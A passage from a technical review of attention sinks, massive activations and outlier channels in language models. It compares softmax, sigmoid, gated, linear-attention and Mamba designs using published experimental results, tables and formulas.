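| ELU + 1 | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |
| ELU + 1 applied to query and key separately | Yes | 53.7% | 4.19 |

The exponential evidently does not create sinks. Sigmoid weights divided by their sum gave more sinks than softmax, while the same weights without the division gave almost none. The early form of linear attention in the last row has no softmax but had the most sinks, although its high loss shows that it learned poorly.

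Massive activations followed the same pattern, appearing in models whose attention weights were non-negative and summed to 1 but not in models with independent weights. In a model with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalized sigmoid attention cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Massive activations were again absent. The sink figures for unnormalized models need some care, because the usual threshold could be applied only after dividing the weights by their sum. Ran-Milo's ReLU models also solve their task without a sink, which is consistent with these results.

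With the sum-to-one rule, a head's output can be no longer than its longest value vector. Without the rule, a head that attends to 1,000 tokens could in principle write a vector 1,000 times that length. Yet in these results the design without the limit is the one without spikes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that softmax magnifies its inputs into large outputs.

Without the sum-to-one rule, sigmoid attention produces large outputs at the start of training. Scores start near zero, so each sigmoid weight starts near 0.5, and the weights of 1,000 tokens add up to about 500. Qiu, Huang and colleagues attribute the unstable training that others have reported with sigmoid attention to these large initial outputs.

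### Learned sink keys

Another option keeps the sum-to-one rule but gives each head a dummy token to attend to. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* added a learned key to every head and fixed its value vector at zero. The new key became a sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any. The loss hardly changed (3.72 against 3.73), and massive activations disappeared. Adding only a learned vector to the output left the first token a sink in 17.5% of heads, close to the 18.2% in the unmodified model.

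Placing one learned token at the start of the text also moved the sink, but that token developed massive activations itself. The token passes through the layers, and every head must compute its key from the same vector. A massive activation is therefore still a convenient way to mark the token as the sink, whereas a key stored separately in each head needs no such mark.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the dummy key a fixed value vector and made it longer:

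| Length of the dummy's value vector | Heads with a sink at the dummy | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

As the dummy became noisier, heads stopped using it and attended to the first token again, and the massive activations returned. If the dummy adds a large fixed vector, a head can't use it to do nothing. This is some of the best evidence for the do-nothing account, because only the amount of unwanted output varied.

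### Outlier channels in four released models

Small experiments can remove both kinds of outlier by accident, so released models are a useful check. Qiu, Huang and colleagues ran the same texts through four of them:

| Model | Attention | Attention sink | Massive activations | Outlier channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Softmax | Yes | Yes, over 1,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
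| Qwen3-Next | Gated | Weak | No, peak 38.5 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | Softmax with a learned sink | Only on the learned sink | None found | Yes |

Massive activations are absent from the two models whose attention heads have another way to output almost nothing, but outlier channels remain in all four. This is at best weak evidence that gates or learned sinks remove massive activations, because the models also differ in size, data and training. Qwen3-Next is also a hybrid model, so gating isn't its only difference from Qwen3-235B. The GPT-OSS result conflicts with the measurement by Chen and colleagues, so the learned sink may not have removed that model's massive activations.

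In a controlled experiment in the same paper, an attention gate lowered the peak from 6,000 to 2,800 in models with 2 billion weights, a much smaller drop than in the other studies. The researchers attribute the remaining peak mainly to outlier channels. The learning rate may also matter, since it was about 14 times the one that Sun, Canziani and colleagues used.

Their explanation for the surviving channels is that RMSNorm creates a separate need for outliers. Let $r$ be the outlier channel's share of the vector's length, so that $r = 0.9$ means that the channel's value is 90% as large as the length of the whole vector. If RMSNorm's learned scale for the outlier channel is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest scale $\lambda_{\max}$, the root-mean-square size of the result is at most

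$$\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

In a gated model with 24.6 billion weights, the learned scale of the outlier channel was as low as 0.004, while most others were near 1. With $r = 0.9$, the result is then at most 44% of its usual maximum. The model can thus shrink a layer's whole input by enlarging one channel that the layer barely uses. An attention gate doesn't replace this mechanism, because it acts on a head's output, not each layer's input.

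Two tests support this explanation. When the researchers added a second gate after every RMSNorm, the peak activation in the 2-billion-weight model fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. They also capped every activation in the residual stream during training. Training diverged at a cap of 100 without an attention gate, but with the gate the model trained at a cap of 10 and its loss rose by only 0.003. Large activations evidently contribute little to gated models, even when they occur.

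### Softmax-1 and the optimizer

The main counter-evidence comes from *From Attention to Activation*, which argues that softmax explains the sink but not the outliers. Its remedy for sinks, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_l e^{s_l}} .$$

Softmax-1 is a learned sink with $b$ fixed at 0. A head can output almost nothing by giving every token a strongly negative score. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million weights, softmax-1 alone cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. The paper's headline figure, a fall from 65% to 3.3%, comes from a 1.4-billion-weight model trained with both softmax-1 and a new optimizer.

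The paper introduced that optimizer, OrthoAdam, because outliers persisted after the sinks had gone. Adam scales each weight's step separately, using running averages of the gradient and of its square. The largest weights in the trained models belonged to the same channels as the outliers, so the researchers suspected that this scaling favours particular channels. OrthoAdam multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's averages in the rotated coordinates and rotates the resulting step back, so no single channel has a special status in the update.

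Models with 130 million weights show the effect of each change separately. The peaks are averages over layers:

| Model | Change | Peak at first token | Peak at other tokens | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 7,018 | 1,015 | 515 | 142 |
| | Softmax-1 | 1,134 | 968 | 175 | 144 |
| | OrthoAdam | 4,285 | 433 | 446 | 20 |
| | Both | 318 | 262 | 10 | 7 |
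| Llama 2 design | None | 4,623 | 1,627 | 435 | 170 |
| | Softmax-1 | 1,340 | 1,230 | 208 | 181 |
| | OrthoAdam | 4,686 | 1,629 | 436 | 170 |
| | Both | 161 | 157 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, the two changes mainly reduce different outliers. Softmax-1 cut the first token's peak sixfold, almost to the level of the other tokens, whose peak barely changed. OrthoAdam cut the other tokens' peak by more than half but left most of the first token's spike. These results fit the idea that the need for a sink causes spikes and the optimizer causes outlier channels. The paper similarly concludes that sinks and outliers are unrelated phenomena.

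The Llama results don't fit such a clean division. The OrthoAdam optimizer had no effect there on its own, but adding it to softmax-1, which gives heads a way to do nothing, reduced the kurtosis at other tokens from 181 to 7.

Normalization also matters. In shorter GPT-2 runs with softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0 when RMSNorm had a single learned scale and 381 when each channel had its own scale, as in Llama. Restoring ordinary softmax instead raised it to 323. Removing Adam's preference for particular channels is therefore not enough by itself. The effect of per-channel scales also fits Qiu, Huang and colleagues' account of RMSNorm, since a single shared scale can't turn down one channel after normalization.

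Large outliers don't seem to be necessary for learning. With both changes, the 1.4-billion-weight model reached a perplexity of 13.3, against 13.4 for the standard version, and its average first-token peak was 182 instead of 56,798. After the researchers rounded both versions' weights to four bits, perplexity was 13.6 with the changes and 3,578 without them. They trained the two largest models only with both changes or neither, so the effect of each change alone is unknown above 130 million weights.

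The gating results are strong evidence that Adam alone doesn't cause the spikes. The Qwen team; Sun, Canziani and colleagues; and Kim and colleagues all trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and their gated models still had far smaller peaks than their ungated ones. With the same optimizer, adding an input-dependent gate to each head reduced one peak from 3,818 to about 200. Adam may still be needed for spikes to form, but it doesn't produce them when heads can shut themselves off.

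The evidence on outlier channels is more favourable to the optimizer explanation, though adding gates after RMSNorm reduced the remaining peaks without changing the optimizer. None of these studies trained the same gated model with both Adam and OrthoAdam, so the optimizer's contribution to the outliers that remain after gating is unknown.

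## How linear attention and Mamba mix tokens, and where their values can grow

A softmax head can suppress its output by attending to a sink token, because its attention weights sum to 1 and any weight on the sink reduces the weight on other tokens. Most recent linear attention layers don't normalize their weights this way, so raising one token's score leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged, and a sink can't suppress the output. Their output can also be longer than the longest value vector, which is impossible in a softmax head.

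### Replacing the softmax with a running state

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, derive linear attention by using the plain score in place of its exponential and dropping the denominator. Leaving out constant scale factors, the output for token $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t .$$

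The middle step only moves the brackets. The exponential in softmax blocks this step, because $e^{q \cdot k}$ doesn't split neatly into a part for the query and a part for the key. The matrix $S_t$, called the state, doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can keep a single copy and update it as each token arrives:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top .$$

With keys and values of length 128, the state holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. A softmax head has to store every key and value, or 256,000 numbers after 1,000 tokens.

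In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) derive the same recurrence by removing the softmax from a Transformer's attention. They report that this conversion works poorly on its own, so they load the attention weights into Mamba layers, which have a larger state.

The earliest linear attention kept a denominator, so its weights still summed to 1. It passed queries and keys through a function with only positive outputs, such as ELU + 1. Sinks were common in that design. Newer designs drop the denominator as well.

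### The update rules side by side

The designs differ mainly in what they do to the old state when a new token arrives. In each, the layer reads the state as $S_t q_t$.

| Design | State update |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| RetNet (fixed decay) | $S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ |
| Gated linear attention | $S_t = G_t \odot S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ |
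| DeltaNet | $S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ |
| Mamba | $S_t = e^{-a\Delta_t} \odot S_{t-1} + (\Delta_t \odot v_t)\,k_t^\top$ |

RetNet multiplies the whole state by a constant $\gamma$ slightly below 1 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a token from 100 steps ago has 37% of its original weight. Gated linear attention replaces the constant with a matrix $G_t$ of numbers between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token, so it can shrink some entries of the state and keep others.

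DeltaNet corrects old entries instead of fading them. The product $S_{t-1}k_t$ is what the state would return for a query equal to $k_t$, and the rule replaces a fraction $\beta_t$ of it with the new value $v_t$. If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the state then returns exactly $v_t$ for that key. Gated DeltaNet also fades the state by a factor $\alpha_t$. Mongaras and Larson (2026) describe it in *2Mamba2Furious* as a combination of Mamba-2 and DeltaNet.

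Mamba comes from work on state-space models. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) starts with a continuous-time system, $h'(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t)$, and turns it into a token-by-token rule by choosing a step size $\Delta$. Earlier state-space models used the same $\Delta$, $B$ and output matrix $C$ for every token, whereas Mamba computes all three from the current token. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result is a form of linear attention in which $B$ acts as the key, $x$ as the value and $C$ as the query.

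The step size $\Delta_t$ multiplies the new entry and also sets the decay factor on the old state, $e^{-a\Delta_t}$, where $a$ is a learned positive number. When $\Delta_t$ is close to zero, the state barely changes. When it is large, the old state nearly vanishes and the new token is added at a large scale.

Mamba then multiplies what it reads from the state by an output gate, channel by channel, before applying a final matrix. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the same two controls in Mamba-2, an input-dependent decay between 0 and 1 and an input-dependent multiplier on the output.

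Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the recurrence to recover the attention weights it implies. For one channel, the weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\Big) \bar{B}_j ,$$

where $\bar{A}_k$ holds the decays at step $k$ and $\bar{B}_j = \Delta_j B_j$. These weights can be negative or larger than 1, and no softmax ties a row of them together.

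### Outputting nothing without a sink

When all of a head's scores are zero, softmax attention outputs the plain average of the values, while linear attention without a denominator outputs zero. To output almost nothing, a linear attention head needs only a query that is small or perpendicular to the keys that matter, rather than a score lead of 11.5 and a token with a tiny value vector. A layer can also suppress its output by using the decay to clear its state or by setting its output gate near zero.

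Recurrent layers often normalize what they read from the state, and the position of that step affects whether the output gate can shrink the whole layer's output. According to Mongaras and Larson, who wrote out the forward pass from the official code, Mamba-2 applies the output gate first, then an RMSNorm across all heads, then the output matrix. If the gate shrinks every channel by a factor of 100, the RMSNorm scales them all back up. The gate can therefore shrink some heads or channels relative to others, but not the whole layer's output. The original Mamba block, as Ali and colleagues write it, has no normalization between the gate and the output matrix, so its gate can shrink the whole output.

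Outliers may therefore be useful in Mamba-2 too. A very large channel entering the RMSNorm would shrink all the others, and if the output matrix gave that channel no weight, the layer would output almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues proposed this kind of rescaling for outlier channels, though here it would happen inside a layer. The forward pass makes this possible but doesn't establish that it happens in trained models.

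Mongaras and Larson also tested how much the output gate helps. In models with about 300 million weights, adding it to plain linear attention left the test loss at 3.13, and adding it to their best combination of other parts raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.78. But in the Qwen team's experiments, gates on softmax heads clearly lowered perplexity. This difference would fit the idea that linear attention heads can already output nothing without a gate, but the RMSNorm after the gate may also weaken the gate's effect, and Mongaras and Larson did not measure activations.

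### How large the state can get

Suppose every token adds the same update, of size 1, to the state. With a constant decay of 0.99, the total approaches

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100 .$$

The state reaches half of this after 69 tokens and 99% of it after 459. With no decay, the state equals the number of tokens. The table extends the example to the other rules and gives upper limits on the state's overall size, assuming keys of length 1 and value vectors no longer than 1.

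| Rule | After 1,000 tokens | After 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Decay 0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Decay 0.99, new entries multiplied by 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Delta rule, no decay | 32 | 1,000 |
| Delta rule with decay 0.99 | 7 | 7 |

The delta rule stops repeated writes from accumulating, because writing the same key and value a second time changes nothing. Each step adds at most 1 to the squared size of the state, so the size can still grow with the square root of the text's length if the keys keep pointing in new directions.

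Multiplying new entries by one minus the decay turns the sum back into roughly an average. Mamba does this approximately through its step size. With $a = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, the smallest initial step in the Mamba-2 code, the decay is 0.999. Entries of size 1 could then add up to 1,000, but Mamba also multiplies each new entry by about 0.001, so the total is about 1.

The protection weakens when the step $\Delta$ is large. Gu and Dao's exact formula multiplies the new entry by $(1-e^{-a\Delta})/a$, which never exceeds $1/a$. The versions that Han and colleagues and Ali and colleagues give multiply it by $\Delta$, which has no upper limit. The two multipliers are nearly equal for small steps, but with $a = 1$ and a step of 10, the exact formula gives almost 1 and the simpler one gives 10. A single token could therefore write an unusually large value into a Mamba state.

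Gated linear attention has a limit of 100 if none of its gates exceeds 0.99, but 1,000 if they stay at 0.999. The few measurements available suggest that typical gates are much lower. When Han and colleagues added Mamba's decay to a vision model with linear attention, the average decay value was about 0.2 in early layers and 0.6 to 0.8 in deeper ones. These averages correspond to limits of 1.25 in early layers and 2.5 to 5 in deeper ones. However, an average can hide a few entries with decay values close to 1, and image models may need less memory than language models.

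A gate can also get stuck near 1, where the gradient of a sigmoid gate $g$, which is $g(1-g)$, almost vanishes. Lu, Kobyzev and colleagues (2025), in *REGLA*, started gates at extreme values and found that ordinary ones struggled to leave them. Their remedy adds a second learned gate $r$ and uses

$$F = (1-r)\,g^2 + r\,\big(1-(1-g)^2\big),$$

which still lies between 0 and 1 but passes larger gradients near the ends. With it, gates spread over a wide range and tended to settle at values clearly below 1.

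The worst case also requires every update to point the same way. Unrelated updates partly cancel, and with a decay of 0.99 their sum is about 7 times as large as one update. Without decay, the sum grows with the square root of the sequence length, reaching about 32 times the size of one update after 1,000 tokens.

This growth does not produce the usual massive activations, which sit mostly on the first token. The state is not part of the residual stream, and accumulation makes values larger later in a text. If state growth did leak into the residual stream, values there would rise with position.

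### Growth within a single token

Linear attention can also amplify a token without any accumulation. At the first token the state contains one entry, and a head outputs $(q_1 \cdot k_1)\,v_1$. That is a product of three projections of the same input. RMSNorm fixes the input's length at $\sqrt d$, so

$$\lVert o_1 \rVert \le \sigma(W_Q)\,\sigma(W_K)\,\sigma(W_V)\; d^{3/2} .$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, the last factor is 262,144, compared with 4,096 for a SwiGLU feed-forward layer and 64 for a single softmax head. Trained weights won't come near these upper bounds, but an unnormalized linear attention head has more room to amplify its input than the feed-forward layers that produce the spikes in Llama.

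Normalizing the output removes this route to large values. After Mamba-2's RMSNorm, a vector with 4,096 channels has a length of 64, ignoring the learned scales, whatever the state contains. To write a value of 2,600 into the residual stream, the output matrix would have to stretch that vector by a factor of at least 41. The normalization limits the size of the output, as the weighted average does in softmax attention, but it applies after the tokens have been combined, so the state itself can still be large.

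### Training failures and their remedies

Several teams have reported problems consistent with this arithmetic, although few measured activations. Yang and colleagues cite a hypothesis that the missing decay partly explains why plain linear attention becomes unstable on long texts. Their gated version, trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, processed more than 20,000 tokens without a significant rise in perplexity, so its state apparently didn't grow out of control.

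The most direct evidence on the size of values comes from Han and colleagues, who replaced softmax with linear attention in an image classifier with 28 million weights. The model reached 77.6% accuracy with the denominator that makes attention weights sum to one, and 72.4% without it. Removing the denominator also made the lengths of the token vectors much more uneven, especially in the last two layers. Han and colleagues argue that a token with a longer vector gets larger scores with every other token, so it produces a longer output and dominates the rest. In their model, dropping the sum-to-one rule made differences between tokens larger, the opposite of what happened in the small language models with sigmoid attention. A missing output normalization may explain the contrast, since a plain product of query and key has no upper limit, while a sigmoid does.

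Lu and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by bounding the scores. They replace each query or key vector $z$ with $\exp(z - \max(z))$, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1, so a score can't exceed the number of dimensions $d$. For keys, the published formula takes the maximum over the whole text, including later tokens, which aren't available when a model generates one token at a time. They also prove that, for random inputs, the variance of a score is $d$ with plain vectors and about $47d$ with exponential ones, so they rescale the scores.

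Bounded scores turned out not to be enough. With the new function in place, they trained small models on 8 million tokens with and without a normalization layer after attention:

| Starting point | With normalization | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, WikiText-103 | 33.9 | 40.6 |
| Pretrained weights, SlimPajama | 36.9 | 73.0 |

The figures are perplexities. Lu and colleagues suspect that, without the denominator, the variance of the output grows with the length of the text. The variance grows this way in the unrelated-updates example, and even when each score is bounded, a sum over thousands of them can still grow large. But the runs were very short, and perplexity alone can't confirm the cause.

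In *SF-Mamba*, Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) replaced the Mamba blocks in an image model with linear attention. Training then became unstable in mixed precision, which uses shorter number formats to save time, so they had to use 32-bit numbers throughout. They say this matches the experience of Han and colleagues, whose design they used, and that their own version of Mamba stayed stable. They report neither activation sizes nor a cause. Large outputs could be to blame, but so could division by a very small sum, just as easily, because this form of linear attention has a denominator.

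Mongaras and Larson tested a variant of Mamba-2 that squares each score and then divides by the sum of the weights. It trained stably at 300 million parameters, but at 700 million, values grew from step to step until training failed. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so each output is a weighted average, and a missing sum-to-one rule can't explain the growth. One possible cause is the step size, which still multiplied the values although a separate projection set the decay. Separating the two removes the link that keeps a Mamba state from growing, and leaves a positive multiplier with no upper limit. Mongaras and Larson fixed the larger model by dropping the step size, which is consistent with this explanation.

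Full 32-bit precision also helped, but ran at about an eighth of the speed. The faster format covers the same range of magnitudes with fewer digits, so the numbers weren't too large for it to represent. Large values do make rounding worse, because small contributions disappear when added to them.

### What these models share with Transformers

Most linear attention models keep the rest of the Transformer. Mongaras and Larson, for example, replaced only the attention block of a Llama 2 design and kept the residual stream, the RMSNorm before each layer and the SwiGLU feed-forward layers. When Wang and colleagues converted trained Transformers, they froze the original feed-forward layers, so any feed-forward layer that could write a spike before the conversion still has the weights to do it.

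The original Mamba has no separate feed-forward layer, but its block multiplies two branches together, as SwiGLU does. One branch passes through the state and the other through a projection and SiLU. The block multiplies them channel by channel, then applies an output matrix. In SwiGLU, neither branch carries information from earlier tokens. Mamba therefore still has the kind of multiplication that can turn moderate values into a spike.

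The trigger may work less reliably in linear attention. In softmax attention, the first token's weight on itself is always 1, but in linear attention it is $q_1 \cdot k_1$, which varies with the token and can be negative. Output normalization removes the differences in size but not in sign. The first token is still the only one with nothing before it, but it would be harder to identify with a single fixed direction.

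These mechanisms lead to different predictions for the two kinds of outlier. Models made entirely of linear attention or Mamba layers should have fewer and smaller massive activations, because their heads have little use for a sink, but spikes are still possible because the amplifier remains. Outlier channels should persist, because these models still use the Adam optimizer and RMSNorm, which the channels may serve to rescale. In hybrid models, the remaining softmax layers still need a sink, and they can all use the same spike in the shared residual stream, so replacing most of the softmax layers won't necessarily shrink the peak.

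## Peak activations in matched softmax, linear and hybrid models

The ideal test of whether softmax causes activation outliers would be to train models that differ only in their attention mechanism. Qiu and colleagues came close in the January 2026 paper that also compares four released models. They trained softmax, linear and hybrid models of the same size on the same amount of text, and reported each model's peak activation and final loss.

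### Five models, one recipe

The researchers trained each 2-billion-weight model on 120 billion tokens with a peak learning rate of $4.3 \times 10^{-3}$. The softmax baseline follows the Llama 3 and Qwen3 designs. It has 28 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. When a change altered the number of weights, they adjusted the width of the feed-forward layers to keep the total constant. The hybrids have one softmax layer for every three linear attention layers. "Gated" in the table means the softmax heads have a gate on their output.

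| Attention | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated softmax | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Linear | 510 | 1.933 |
| Hybrid | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| Gated hybrid | 1,100 | 1.921 |

The linear model's peak activation is about a twelfth of the softmax model's. The hybrid, which uses softmax attention in seven of its 28 layers, has a peak 3.5 times the linear model's, and the softmax model's peak is 3.3 times the hybrid's. Gating the softmax layers lowers the peaks but does not change the models' ranking.

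The models with smaller peaks also have lower loss. The linear model's loss is 0.031 below the softmax model's, which corresponds to about 3% lower perplexity, and the hybrids' loss is slightly lower still.

Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations disappear from the linear model but outlier channels persist. Papers often say that linear attention gives "smoother" activations, but in this experiment that describes only the loss of massive activations. Qiu and colleagues don't plot the linear model's activations by token and channel or give a median to compare with the peak of 510, so readers can't check whether massive activations disappear under the usual definition.

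A peak of 510 is also still awkward for quantization. With a single 8-bit scale for the whole tensor, every value smaller than about 2 in magnitude would round to zero. For the softmax model, that threshold would be about 24.

### Outlier-driven rescaling

The linear model's attention weights don't have to sum to one, which explains why it would have no spikes but not why its outlier channels remain. Qiu and colleagues attribute these channels to RMSNorm, which the linear model still applies before every layer and which lets one large channel shrink all the others. They call this effect outlier-driven rescaling and compare it to softmax, where a sink enlarges the denominator and so shrinks the weights of all other tokens.

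To see the size of the effect, suppose that 2,047 of a token's 2,048 channels hold values of magnitude 1 and the remaining channel holds $c$. RMSNorm divides every channel by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2047 + c^2}{2048}} .$$

The last column of the table also applies the learned scale of 0.004 from the 24.6-billion-weight model to the outlier channel.

| Outlier channel $c$ | RMSNorm divides by | Ordinary channels become | Outlier channel becomes | Outlier after its learned scale |
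|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 45 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 32 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 0.41 | 41 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 45 | 0.18 |

With $c = 100$, the layer receives the token's ordinary channels at 41% of their usual size. The outlier has almost no direct influence because its learned scale shrinks it to less than half the size of an ordinary channel, much as a sink token has little direct influence because its value vector is tiny.

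If the outlier channel had the same effect at every token, it would be redundant, because the learned scales could produce the same constant change. The outlier adds something only if its share of the vector varies between tokens, for example 41% at one and 71% at another, or if it helps training in some other way. The paper doesn't measure this variation, and its stated limitations include not investigating why the rescaling is necessary.

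### Removing the outliers

Qiu and colleagues tested their explanation by suppressing the outliers in several ways and then adding gates that could do the rescaling directly. The table shows the main runs. The last column gives the loss of the same model without the change.

| Model | Change | Peak | Loss | Loss without change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Activations capped at 100 | – | Diverged | 1.964 |
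| Softmax | Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.964 |
| Softmax | DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 | 1.964 |
| Softmax | Sigmoid in the feed-forward gate | 1,300 | 1.975 | 1.964 |
| Gated softmax | Activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | 1.957 |
| Gated softmax | DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 32 | 2.041 | 1.957 |
| Gated softmax | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | 1.957 |
| Gated softmax | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | 1.957 |
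| Linear | GatedNorm | 110 | 1.929 | 1.933 |
| Gated hybrid | GatedNorm | 780 | 1.918 | 1.921 |

Clipping the residual stream hurt the softmax model much more when its heads had no gates. Even at a cap of 1,000, the ungated model's loss jumped often during training, and the model ended slightly worse. The researchers attribute the instability mainly to disrupting the attention sinks and less to the outlier channels.

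The clipping result is good evidence about the sinks but weaker evidence about the outlier channels. RMSNorm's output depends only on the relative sizes of the channels, so a model with activations capped at 10 can shrink its ordinary channels to 0.1 and get the same normalized output as a model with one channel at 100 and the rest at 1. The model may therefore rely on the outlier channels more than the small loss increase of 0.003 suggests.

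Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which applies $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$ to each channel, cut the peak to 73 but raised the loss sharply. The paper reports an increase of 0.259 over the softmax baseline, which matches the increase over the gated baseline (1.957). The increase over the ungated baseline is 0.252. Adding attention gates lowered the loss to 2.041, and adding a second gate after each DynamicTanh lowered it to 1.969. This is 0.018 above the RMSNorm model with the corresponding gates, which supports the idea that most of the increase in loss came from losing the ability to rescale.

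Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no such penalty in their 7-billion-weight model. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. In the Qwen experiments, DynamicTanh without gates converged only at $5 \times 10^{-4}$, the lowest of the four rates tried and about a ninth of the baseline's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their baseline at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. RMSNorm and its outliers may help mainly by allowing high learning rates, in which case the penalty would come from the lower rate. Qiu and colleagues report no RMSNorm run at $5 \times 10^{-4}$, so their results can't show whether the penalty comes from the lower rate or from replacing RMSNorm.

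Replacing the SiLU in the feed-forward layers' SwiGLU with a sigmoid limits one of its two factors to between 0 and 1, so the product can no longer grow quadratically. This lowered the softmax model's peak activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised its loss by 0.011. With this change alone, the all-softmax model had a lower peak than the ungated hybrid, which used linear attention in three quarters of its layers.

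The sigmoid version was also no longer worse than SwiGLU once the model had gates on both the attention heads and the RMSNorms. Its loss was 1.948, slightly better than SwiGLU's 1.951. Qiu and colleagues infer that SwiGLU's usual advantage comes largely from its ability to produce outliers.

PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned number before RMSNorm, so a large multiplier lets a smaller activation have the same effect on the denominator. In the 24.6-billion-weight hybrid, the largest multiplier was 7.19, which makes a residual-stream value of 14 count as about 100 in the denominator. PreAffine cut that model's peak activation from 1,960 to 988, and the 2-billion-weight model's from 2,800 to 640.

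However, the large value still exists inside the normalization step, which matters at low precision. Converting the 24.6-billion-weight model to 4-bit weights and activations lowered its average score on eleven benchmarks by 2.76 points with PreAffine and by about 1.5 points without it.

**GatedNorm.** This is the gate after every RMSNorm that cut the gated softmax model's peak to 430. With $y$ as the normalized vector, the layer receives

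$$y' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 y)\big) \odot y ,$$

where $W_1$ reduces the vector to 16 numbers and $W_2$ expands it again. The model can now turn down any channel at any token without an outlier. The gates add 3.7 million weights, which the paper puts at 2% of the 2-billion-weight model, although it is really about 0.2%.

GatedNorm improved the loss slightly in all three types of model. It cut the linear model's peak from 510 to 110, which suggests that outlier channels accounted for most of the peak that remained once the spikes were gone. In the 24.6-billion-weight model, the learned scale furthest from 1 was 0.73 with GatedNorm, compared with 0.004 without it, so no channel needed suppressing after normalization any more. That model's average benchmark score rose from 52.7 to 54.8, and it lost only 1.23 points in the 4-bit conversion.

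Some of these gains have little to do with removing outliers. A simpler version with one gate value for the whole vector reduced the outlier channels about as much as the full version but left the loss close to the baseline. Improving the loss seems to require control over individual channels.

The hybrid results are harder to explain. GatedNorm cut the gated softmax model's peak more than sixfold, to 430, but the gated hybrid's by only a third, to 780. With GatedNorm, the peaks therefore no longer rise with the number of softmax layers. The paper gives no reason for this, and its table lists only one run per configuration, so chance could account for part of the difference.

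Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, deleted spikes from the first token in trained hybrids while freezing the RMSNorm denominator, so that the other channels kept their usual size. Accuracy still fell substantially. The spikes must therefore matter directly as well as through rescaling, perhaps because they mark the first token as the sink. The experiment tested massive activations, so it provides little evidence about outlier channels.

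### What the linear model changed besides softmax

The drop in peak activation from 6,000 with softmax attention to 510 with linear attention is the best direct evidence that softmax leads to massive activations, but softmax isn't the only difference between the two models. For linear attention, Qiu and colleagues cite Gated DeltaNet, which has input-dependent gates that control how fast its state fades, how much each token adds to it and how much the layer outputs. A softmax model with gating is therefore a fairer comparison than the plain one. The gated softmax model peaks at 2,800, which is 5.5 times the linear model's peak, compared with about 12 times for the plain softmax model. With GatedNorm in both models, the ratio falls to about 4.

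The output gates probably don't explain the whole difference. When Su and colleagues removed them from the Gated DeltaNet layers of hybrid models, the spikes grew only modestly. They didn't run this test on models that use only linear attention.

Normalization is another difference. Qiu and colleagues describe their linear attention as having no normalization in the token-mixing step, which must mean that its weights need not sum to 1. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer, which scales every query and key to length 1 and applies RMSNorm to the output before the final matrix. The scores therefore lie between −1 and 1, and the RMSNorm also limits the output. If the Qwen version kept these steps, they could have lowered the peak whether or not the layer used softmax. In the softmax experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, an extra RMSNorm on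 each layer's output cut the peak sevenfold.

Qiu and colleagues' results show that replacing softmax attention with a modern linear attention layer greatly reduces the peak activation. They don't show how much of the reduction comes from removing softmax, because the two models also differ in their gates and normalization. Qiu and colleagues didn't test a softmax model with the same gates and normalization as the linear one, or a linear model without them.

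### One model size and one maximum

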